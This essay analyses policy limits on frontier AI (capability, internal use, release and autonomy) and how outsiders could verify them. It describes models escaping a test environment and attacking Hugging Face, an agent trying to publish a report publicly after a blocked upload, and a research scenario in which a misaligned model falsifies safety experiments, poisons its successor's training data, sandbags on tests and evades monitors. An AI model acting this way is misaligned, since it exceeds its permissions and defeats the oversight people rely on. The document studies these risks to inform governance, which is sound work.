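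Aguirre argues that people should make the important decisions and that, wherever a system acts on its own, its developer should guarantee the limits on what it can do. To do so, the developer would estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs work today for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI will extend them. But somebody would still have to express "a person can always shut it down" as a precise statement about a neural network and the world around it. If that statement were wrong, the proof would not guarantee that a person could shut the system down.

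Aguirre concedes that tool AI would take longer to cure diseases, and that this is a real loss. He argues that humanity can build the stronger systems later, once it can do so safely, whereas a disaster would be permanent. But many people alive now would not live to benefit, as Bostrom emphasises. Aguirre was writing about the systems of 2025, and today's coding agents already combine his three properties to a considerable degree. Following his advice might now mean restricting existing products as well as not building new ones.

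In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it for research. It could also estimate the chance that each action proposed by an ordinary agent would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

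The guard would need a strict threshold. If an agent takes a million actions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Whoever sets the threshold must therefore consider the total number of actions all the agents will take.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. It opposes developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, but would still allow agents with less freedom.

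Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may usually outweigh the benefits, but they see two possible exceptions. One is when the material is so complex that a person's interference would make the result worse, and the other is when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect the outside world. The second exception looks much weaker after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face.

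Microsoft's approach is to train restraint into the model. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own AI that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, communicate in ways people can understand, and treat any violation of the code as a failure. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide models from 2027. Microsoft first asked the public to comment for six weeks. The attack on Hugging Face was "a warning shot", according to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

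The rule about failure addresses a habit of current agents. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude could not upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. Under Microsoft's code, a model in that position should leave the task unfinished. But training a model to accept a limit doesn't guarantee that it will, so a developer would still need permissions that block the action.

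### Turning a predictor into an agent

A model that only answers questions can become an agent with very little extra software. A program prompts the model for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports the result and prompts it again. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which worked roughly this way.

Auto-GPT was famous for getting stuck. Agents became reliable partly because developers trained later models on long tasks with tools, so a rule against such training would have some effect. That effect would shrink as the underlying model improved, because a model that predicts very well what an expert would do next needs little more to work as an expert agent. Scientist AI has the same problem, since someone could ask it for the probability that each of a thousand possible actions would succeed and then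 take the one most likely to succeed.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would also have good reasons to turn AI tools into agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for a human to carry out its advice, and it can learn faster by choosing which experiments to run. If he is right, somebody will convert a useful tool into an agent unless something prevents them.

Developers can prevent much of this while the model stays on their own computers, by refusing requests or closing an account that runs such a loop, but not after they publish the weights. Aguirre would therefore strongly restrict the release of powerful models for anyone to modify. Non-agentic design seems worthwhile as a way to avoid accidentally giving a model its own goals, but it offers little protection against a person who wants an agent.

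### Competition and sudden permission

Companies that make their agents wait for approval will worry about competitors that don't. Anthropic reports that people using auto mode in its team and business plans submit about 25% more code changes. Those who adopted it may already have been more productive, but managers will notice the figure. Pressure also comes from inside firms. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether.

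The difference could be much larger between laboratories. One that reserved 25% of its research for people would have a ceiling of 4, while a rival that reserved 10% would have a ceiling of 10. A company that believed this would probably not keep the stricter rule for long on its own. A common rule would help, and so would making companies pay for the harm their agents do. Zheng and colleagues advise organisations never to give an agent more freedom than they are prepared to answer for, and this is a much stronger restraint when somebody can hold them accountable.

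Some customers prefer to go slowly. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams but at first left it optional for large businesses, so that their administrators could review the change.

Limits on autonomy can also create an overhang. In February, Anthropic used the term "deployment overhang" for the difference between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they had in practice. Chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can grant permission by changing a setting, as Anthropic did for new sessions in August. A government that had held agents at level 2 for several years could move them to level 4 in an afternoon, perhaps during a crisis or because a rival country had done so. Thousands of organisations would then rely on agents whose independent behaviour they had never seen.

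Making permissions harder to raise would reduce this risk. A company could require two senior people to approve each increase, keep payment systems technically separate from its agents, and limit how far permissions can rise at once. While the restrictions are in place, it could also let agents take a small random share of reversible actions without prior approval and have people check those actions carefully afterwards. The company would then learn how agents behave without that approval before it depends on them.

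## Which limit addresses which risk

A limit reduces a risk only if it blocks or delays a step on the way to the harm. For example, an attacker needs access to a model, so keeping the model off the market helps prevent an attack, but it does not prevent an accident in the laboratory that built the model.

### Biological and cyber attacks

A biological attack using AI starts with a model with enough biological knowledge to be useful. An attacker then gets access to the model, gets past its refusals, acquires the materials, and makes and spreads the pathogen. Today's models already have a worrying amount of this knowledge. According to IFP, they can design working virus genomes and significantly outperform human virologists on questions about fixing complex laboratory procedures.

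A limit on capability keeps later models from giving an attacker more information, and a limit on release denies the attacker access to the models. A limit on autonomy achieves little, because the attacker needs only answers and is willing to do the rest by hand.

Cyberattacks need no materials, and an agent can carry out the whole attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agency largely blames freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or model access bought from illegal resellers. Many attackers can therefore already avoid a limit on one company's release.

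### Loss of control and theft

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could lose control of a model before releasing it. In this scenario, the model acquires a goal that nobody intended, and the company puts it to work on research. It could then plant dangerous goals in its successor's training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour when grading another model. It could also use chips meant for experiments to study how to evade its monitors.

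A limit on internal use keeps the model away from work inside the developer's company, and a limit on authority reduces what it can access while doing that work. A limit on public release doesn't restrict the model's internal work or its access.

After release, a model with the same goal could act through its customers' accounts and computers. Limiting autonomy would reduce the damage each copy could do. Delaying release would give the company more time to find the fault. But the goal may have come from an earlier model that helped with training, and only limits on capability or internal use apply at that stage.

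A thief can steal a model as soon as its weights exist somewhere the thief can reach, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards. Clymer and colleagues write that a thief could use stolen AI software to build stronger systems without a team of talented researchers, and that a leaked model might keep improving itself for months or years before becoming extremely dangerous. They expect that protecting the weights against the most capable attackers will take years. A limit on capability could provide some of that time.

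### Concentration of power

A company or government could gain power over everyone else if its AI were far stronger than theirs. IFP mentions advantages in the economy, cyber operations and persuasion. Delaying an AI's release makes such a lead more likely, but waiting a long time before using it internally makes the lead less likely.

Anyone trying to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders. These people can refuse, which has restrained even dictators, but nobody would be left to refuse if AI agents took over their jobs. Limiting the autonomy and authority of AI in armies, police forces and government offices would therefore preserve an important defence against a seizure of power.

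### Jobs and human influence

An AI assistant that needs a worker at every step makes that worker more productive, while an agent that finishes the job alone can replace the worker. CFG, a European think tank, cites a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that job losses could be particularly severe if agents learn to complete longer sequences of tasks unsupervised. A limit on autonomy directly restricts this unsupervised work, whereas limits on capability or release would only delay when employers can buy agents that do it.

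People could also lose influence gradually, without an attack or a sudden jump in capability. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps more importantly because none of these systems can run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how destructive it can be.

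All of this weakens once AI does the work better and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US GDP had stayed around 60% for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If wages disappeared, businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Like an oil state, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on taxing its citizens and could ignore them more easily.

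Each decision along the way could make sense to the person making it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. People might even become richer at first while having less and less say. Attempts to fix one part could make another worse. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost a job, people would depend on a state that no longer relied on them.

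In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would let this happen so quietly. He objects that the scenario contains feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. He argues that people might organise against AI before it became powerful enough to replace them, and that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social conflict. He compares this to a bank run, in which people bring down a bank because they believe it is about to fail.

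That is a fair criticism, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest. They think a state with AI-powered surveillance and police could stop unrest before it had any effect. Resistance would therefore have to come early, and it could be poorly targeted. IFP worries that a political backlash would produce broad bans on new data centres, which would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous research.

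### Risks against limits

The table compares each limit with having no limit. It assumes that the limit applies to all leading developers and that the waiting period for internal use is about nine months. It covers only the time when the limit is in force, so it leaves out any overhang.

| Risk | Frontier capability | Internal use | Public release | Autonomy and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
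| Cyber misuse | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Loss of control in a laboratory | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps |
| Loss of control after release | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Theft of model weights | Helps | Little effect | Hurts | Little effect |
| Concentration of power | Helps | Helps | Hurts | Helps |
| Rapid job loss | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
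| Gradual loss of human influence | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |

Capability limits help with every risk in the table because stronger models make them all worse. But they mostly postpone the harm, and they leave existing models in use. They also postpone more benefits, such as new medicines, than the other limits do.

How much a halt to AI development would reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment is debatable, since Kulveit and colleagues think many small advances could cause it without a breakthrough. If development stopped today, companies could still give current models every decision they can handle. But the full process requires machines that outcompete people at almost everything, so a halt before that point would prevent the worst of it.

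A capability limit could also concentrate power, because somebody has to enforce it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to tighten their control of frontier AI for national security reasons, and warns that this control could end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". IFP wants to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. The table's entry is "helps" because a limit on all leading developers slows the growth of any one company's lead. If the government exempted its own projects, the entry should be "hurts".

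Limits on internal use have little effect on misuse and job loss. They slow the arrival of stronger models, but a company that can't use its newest model for research has more reason to sell it quickly. These two effects roughly cancel out.

*Beware delaying public deployment* would probably change the rating for release limits' effect on loss of control in a laboratory from "little effect" to "hurts", on the grounds that a hidden surge in AI progress leaves society less able to respond. That seems right for a delay of years. With a delay of a few months, outsiders would still see roughly how fast AI was improving, and seeing the newest model a little sooner would not by itself let them stop what was happening inside the company.

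According to the post, a release limit also probably would not stop a model capable of taking over the world. A footnote suggests that a model too dangerous to use inside or outside the company may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. The entry for loss of control after release is "helps" because most faulty models will be much weaker than one that could take over the world, and a delay gives staff time to catch them.

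Limiting autonomy helps prevent a seizure of power only while the people in charge obey the limit. A ruler who controls an AI system's permissions can change them. The limit is much stronger if changing it requires the consent of several institutions.

### When protection from one risk increases another

Delaying release keeps a dangerous model from criminals, but it also gives the company and its chosen partners an advantage over everyone else. Wide release avoids giving them that advantage but lets criminals use the model. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry about a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as well as by AI itself, so they want many parties, within and across countries, to keep their access to frontier AI. CFG says in another analysis that open models help prevent the concentration of power, but only with strong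 defences against misuse.

Clymer and colleagues accept that spreading AI can strengthen defences and keep a few people from holding all the power. But they recommend caution once models can rapidly improve themselves to the point where they could cause a catastrophe, until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay would probably make misuse worse in the long term, because the worst weapons may be ones that future superintelligences invent. Protection against those would depend more on how well society had handled the arrival of advanced AI in general than on particular cyber or biological defences.

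Giving selected defenders access is a partial solution. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had found that frontier models often refused their requests. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes two levels of access, one of which gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to their work.

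Giving approved defenders access to a withheld model reduces the drawbacks of withholding it, but the company or the government still decides who counts as a defender. A small hospital may need protection as much as a large bank but be much less likely to get it. Publishing the criteria, allowing appeals and letting more than one organisation approve applicants would help.

A limit on autonomy has a similar drawback. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If the law required a person to approve every AI action, only honest companies would comply. An attack might then take minutes while the fix waited for approval. A blanket approval rule could therefore change the rating for cyber misuse from "little effect" to "hurts". A better rule would let defensive agents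 make reversible changes on their own, such as disconnecting an infected computer.

### GPT-6 Astra under each limit

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity, shows which risks each limit would leave unaddressed. SecurityWeek reported that it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control.

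Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more alarming result from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

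Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. The institute had spent five months building the network. It switched off the models' safeguards for the test, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore better evidence of what a stolen or unguarded Astra could do than of what a customer could do.

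A halt to frontier training just after Astra would have prevented GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed a median of only 15.4 hours and $168, but Astra itself would still exist. Preventing Astra would have required a halt while the best model on sale failed Zero Energy every time. OpenAI recognised the danger only once it had a model to test, so a capability limit that depends on proof of danger will often come after the dangerous model has been built.

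A nine-month limit on internal use would have kept Astra from helping to build its successor, but OpenAI could still have sold Astra to the public. The limit also might not have prevented another incident like the attack on Hugging Face, since most proposals exempt safety testing. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

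If OpenAI had limited Astra's release to vetted defenders, most criminals would have lost access to it. Staff could still have misused it, and a foreign government could still have stolen it. The protection would also have ended once an open model matched Astra. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one as skilled as Astra will appear around March or April 2027.

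GLM-5.3 is already dangerous. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

This weakens the case for giving defenders a head start, because each fix they publish can show attackers where the flaw is. Defenders are now publishing a great many fixes. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) recounts that so many critical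 flaws came to light that month that people began calling it "Black October". A head start is still worthwhile, but software companies also need to deliver fixes much faster after publishing them.

A limit on Astra's autonomy would mainly reduce the scale of attacks. An attacker could use it against 100 networks like Zero Energy for about $43,000, or $429 each. If someone had to approve each step, a single network would take about a working week, and all 100 would take one person about two years. But a determined criminal could hire more people or write a program that clicks "approve". The limit would help more in OpenAI's own tests, where restricting an agent's network access can keep a mistake from affecting the outside world.

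OpenAI combined tighter security with partial limits on internal work, network access and release, which covered more routes to harm than any single limit would have. But even all four limits together would leave GLM-5.3 available unless they also applied to the people who publish and use open models.

### Why people choose different limits

Someone who expects a major cyberattack next year has good reason to limit public release first. Someone more afraid of a misaligned model building its own successor would limit internal use or research compute, and might want early release so outsiders can see what is coming. Someone who expects AI to stay under control but gradually take over people's decisions would limit autonomy first.

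The choice of limit depends as much on when a risk arrives as on how large it is. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while METR predicts in a simple forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the earlier date is right, governments have little more than a year to prepare a limit on internal use. If both dates are far too early, the more urgent problem may be how much authority companies give to the agents they already have.

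MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to worry about speed itself. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster, without people thinking any faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They do not claim this pace would be worse overall, and they recommend preparing for it. But someone who expects many crises at once may prefer a capability limit, because it slows the arrival of all of them.

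People who accept the same forecasts can also disagree. Suppose a six-month delay in release would cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance of a permanent seizure of power from 3% to 4%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would favour the delay, because the total risk falls from 7% to 6%. Someone who thinks a permanent seizure of power is three times as bad would oppose it, because the weighted total rises from 13 (4 + 3 × 3) to 14 (2 + 3 × 4).

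IFP hopes clear thresholds can help the different camps agree. A sceptic and a worried researcher could both support a rule that applies only if automated research reaches a certain speed, since the sceptic expects it never will. This is a good way to handle disagreements about forecasts, but it would not help the two people in the earlier example, who already agree on every probability.

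## What outsiders can observe and enforce

A rule that applies once research passes a certain speed works only if someone can measure that speed. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring the company's research speed, and its estimate still had a wide margin of error. Some other limits are far easier to check because the evidence is public.

### Releases and training runs

Nobody can secretly sell a model to the general public. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every customer could confirm it within minutes, and the government didn't need inspectors to check.

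A company could still obscure whether a release is public by calling a wide launch a preview, adding "selected partners" until it had thousands of them, or putting the model inside a product with another name. A regulator could prevent much of this by counting access as public above a set number of users. Outsiders can then check that a company obeys a release limit, but they can't see how long a finished model has been waiting, so they can't tell how large the gap between its internal and public models has become.

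Frontier training also leaves physical evidence, because it needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030. Satellites and infrared sensors can detect a site of that size, but this evidence shows only that a company could be training a model there.

A power meter gives a better clue to whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. In pretraining, huge numbers of chips work in step, so their power use is high and peaks together. Customers' requests arrive at different times, so serving them can draw less power, and draw it more evenly. Early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial if nobody is trying to hide anything. A company that wanted to hide its training could disguise the pattern by giving up some computing power, and nobody knows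 yet whether meters would still work.

Training also no longer happens in one large run. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips reach that total in about 29 days. If the developer split the same work into ten equal stages, each would take about three days and none would reach the threshold alone. A regulator would therefore have to add up every stage that contributed to a model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it uses much of its computing power to let the model attempt tasks, and metered usage looks much the same when a model is serving customers, so the regulator would end up relying on the company's own records.

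Auditors could also test the models. If a halt is working, the score of the best internal model should stop rising. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for attempts to hide it. Neither method would work on a model the auditors didn't know about.

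### Compute shares

Nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether 70% of its chips are serving customers. An inspector inside can start by checking the company's records of chip use. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its records should account for all of them. If 48,000 are missing, that is only 2% of the total, but the 70/25 rule limits capability research to 5%, so the missing hours could increase that research by two fifths.

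The inspector also has to check the labels. Random sampling keeps the work fairly small. If the company has mislabelled 5% of its chip-hours, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a violation. If it has mislabelled 0.5%, the same chance requires about 600 checks. The inspector has to sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because one forbidden training run may use as much computing power as millions of customer requests. IFP compares such checks to tax audits, which deter cheating even though nobody examines every receipt.

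Some cheating would pass this test, such as selling computing power to a friendly firm that sends back training data. To catch it, an inspector would have to examine contracts and track data as well as chips. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. A large diversion would be hard to keep secret because engineers and finance staff would both have to know about it.

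The main obstacle for outsiders at present is getting permission. Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks but dropped the planned check on how it divided computing power between capability and safety. A compute share would depend on that kind of figure.

### Whether a model is helping with AI research

To enforce a waiting period, outsiders have to establish which model answered a request and whether the answer helped with AI research. The first is easy, because the company's servers must have that information. The second is a matter of judgement, which the AI Futures Project wants auditors to make by looking at a model's activity. It thinks this is doable after some trial and error.

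The number of requests is a problem, though. Suppose that during a waiting period, staff send the new model 10 million requests for safety, security and product work, and 1% of them actually serve capability research. If an automatic filter caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would raise 293,000 alerts, 198,000 of them false. The company would know more about each case than the auditor and would have a strong incentive to dispute the alerts. IFP suggests that some rules of this type may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows reinforcement learning only if it is meant to improve alignment.

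A blunter rule would be much easier to enforce. It could bar research teams from using the new model except for safety work in a separate environment that records everything. The auditor would mostly check accounts and access rights, and an employee who borrowed a colleague's login would know they were cheating. The rule would prevent some useful safety research, and it wouldn't stop a researcher from asking a competitor's newer model for help on a private laptop.

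An eleven-week investigation is too slow to enforce a 14-day wait, so the auditors would have to be in place before the model was finished.

### Permissions at thousands of companies

Evidence about what agents are allowed to do is the most scattered. A developer sees the requests that reach its model, but usually can't see whether a customer's payment system would block an order or whether a manager must approve it. When Anthropic tried to measure human involvement in agents' actions, it could establish only an upper limit.

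Approval records are also easy to produce without real oversight. A company could show an inspector a million approvals from an employee who clicked "yes" all day. The inspector would learn more by planting a few dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers. Banks and hospitals already have supervisors who could add such tests to their inspections. Most other businesses don't have them, and sending inspectors to all of those businesses would be very expensive.

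For those businesses, enforcement would probably come after something went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is meant to ensure that the largest developers can shut their systems down. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would also require incident reports and preserve forensic records.

Oversight is easier inside a laboratory because one company controls all the permissions. An auditor could check how long agents run without a person steering them, and who approved each change to the training system. The auditor would find it harder to establish whether that person understood the change.

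### What each tool can prove

Verification tools differ in what they prove, and several of them are still only designs.

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors | Whether records and staff accounts match the company's claims | Whatever the company withholds | In use by agreement, with varying access |
| Protected whistleblowers | That somebody saw a violation | Whether there are others | Partial legal protection |
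| Records of compute use | What the company says each chip was doing | False labels and unlisted chips | Companies hold them and disclose little |
| Power meters and network taps | What kind of work the chips are probably doing | Its purpose | Not proven against deliberate disguise |
| Hardware attestation | Which software ran on a particular chip | Its purpose, and what other chips did | Limited versions exist |
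| Re-running samples of work | Whether a declared job matches its description | Undeclared jobs | Not mature |
| Data centres restricted to inference | That the chips can't easily train a frontier model together | Who is using the models they run | Still to be built |

With *hardware attestation*, a chip checks the software loaded onto it and signs a report with a secret key that its maker built in. An outsider who trusts the maker can then confirm which program ran. Nvidia's Confidential Computing already does some of this. During a waiting period, a company could use attestation to prove that a research cluster ran only approved models. A company with physical control of a chip might tamper with it, though the AI Futures Project considers this unlikely in domestic enforcement.

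A *network tap* measures or inspects the traffic between computers. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, while a model that answers customers sends out mostly text. A data centre could therefore be restricted to inference by dividing its chips into groups too small to train a model alone and physically capping the bandwidth between them. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. A connection of 10 megabytes a second would let each group send out thousands of short answers every second, but a full exchange of updates, at two terabytes, would take more than two days, and training needs a great many such exchanges. Engineers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the cap would need a wide safety margin.

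Such a data centre could still run research agents or generate training data, because both are forms of inference. It would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a halt to large-scale training than for enforcing a limit on internal use. An auditor checking a compute share would still need to know who the customers were. Taps that read the traffic could help, but they would expose customers' conversations unless engineers found a way to keep those conversations private.

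Cryptography might remove some of the need for trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else, but it currently takes far too much computing. An earlier series of prize competitions for this kind of cryptography paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. Another idea is to let an AI system inspect a company's secrets, report only whether the company has broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped. The company might trick the inspector, so IFP would want several methods to give the same result.

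By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. IFP recommends a consortium, led jointly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the industry, to build working verification tools. It would provide test hardware, which is a bottleneck because one rack-scale system can cost over $3 million and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. It would also hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. The last step would be a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund separate programmes, since most of the promising ideas don't have a prototype yet.

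A rule that started in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people, such as auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

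A company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and more scrutiny of models before both internal and external deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised the original FRONTIER Act for relying on a private audit market that it believed would take years to set up. IFP would rather the government build up its own expertise, with at least $84 million a year for CAISI and staff posted inside the companies.

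### Laws and bills

Existing laws mostly require companies to report what they do, while the strongest proposals in Congress would let the government stop them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Law or bill | What it acts on | How | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
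| California's SB 53 | Release and internal use | Published safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Enacted |
| New York's RAISE Act | Release and internal use | Similar duties to SB 53 | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | Release, and arguably internal use | Duties to assess and manage risk | Law, with rules for general-purpose models in application |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mainly release | Independent evaluation and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Bill before Congress |
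| MONITOR Act | Public release | Approval required before release | Bill before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | All four quantities | Tests before internal or external use, with possible limits on capability growth, inputs and automation | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Frontier capability | Ban on superintelligence and listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Bill before Congress |

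SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary every quarter. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a catastrophic danger. These provisions don't limit what a company may do with an internal model. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

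The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* puts the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act at $3 million. Some OpenAI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and at that rate one researcher would spend $3 million in about 130 days. State AI laws are also under threat because a presidential order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over them.

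It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. The Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and it exempts research and testing before that point. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that a company that uses its own system in the EU may be putting it into service, even if no customer sees it. The Act might apply even if the system runs abroad and staff in the EU use only its output.

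The main obstacle is an exemption for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly. It argues that EU chemicals law separates scientific research from research aimed at a product, and that a model that helps to build the next commercial model seems to fall on the product side. The argument is persuasive, but Apollo Research called the question open. If the narrow reading is right, the Act would cover a model once staff were using it, but not its earlier training.

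Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill has changed a good deal since then. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counted harm from a model's development, storage and use as catastrophic risk, so a company couldn't avoid the bill by not releasing a dangerous model. Developers would have had to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks of internal use. That version would also have overridden some state laws, while none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

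The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. It would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies. Celeste Maloy, the Act's one Republican sponsor, calls this "an outside set of eyes" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

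Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, the limits on automation could not begin until July 2028. Altman wants OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason, which argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, reported that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The narrower ban would affect less of the industry but would be harder to enforce. Every leading laboratory already uses AI to improve AI, so the law would have to define how much is allowed. A ban on training any model unless humans make specified decisions would at least give auditors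 something definite to check.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Any threshold based on the speed of research would require such tracking first. In an earlier attempt to collect such information, the government used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to obtain private reports on frontier development, but it never completed a rule to make the reporting permanent.

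### What developers are asked to disclose

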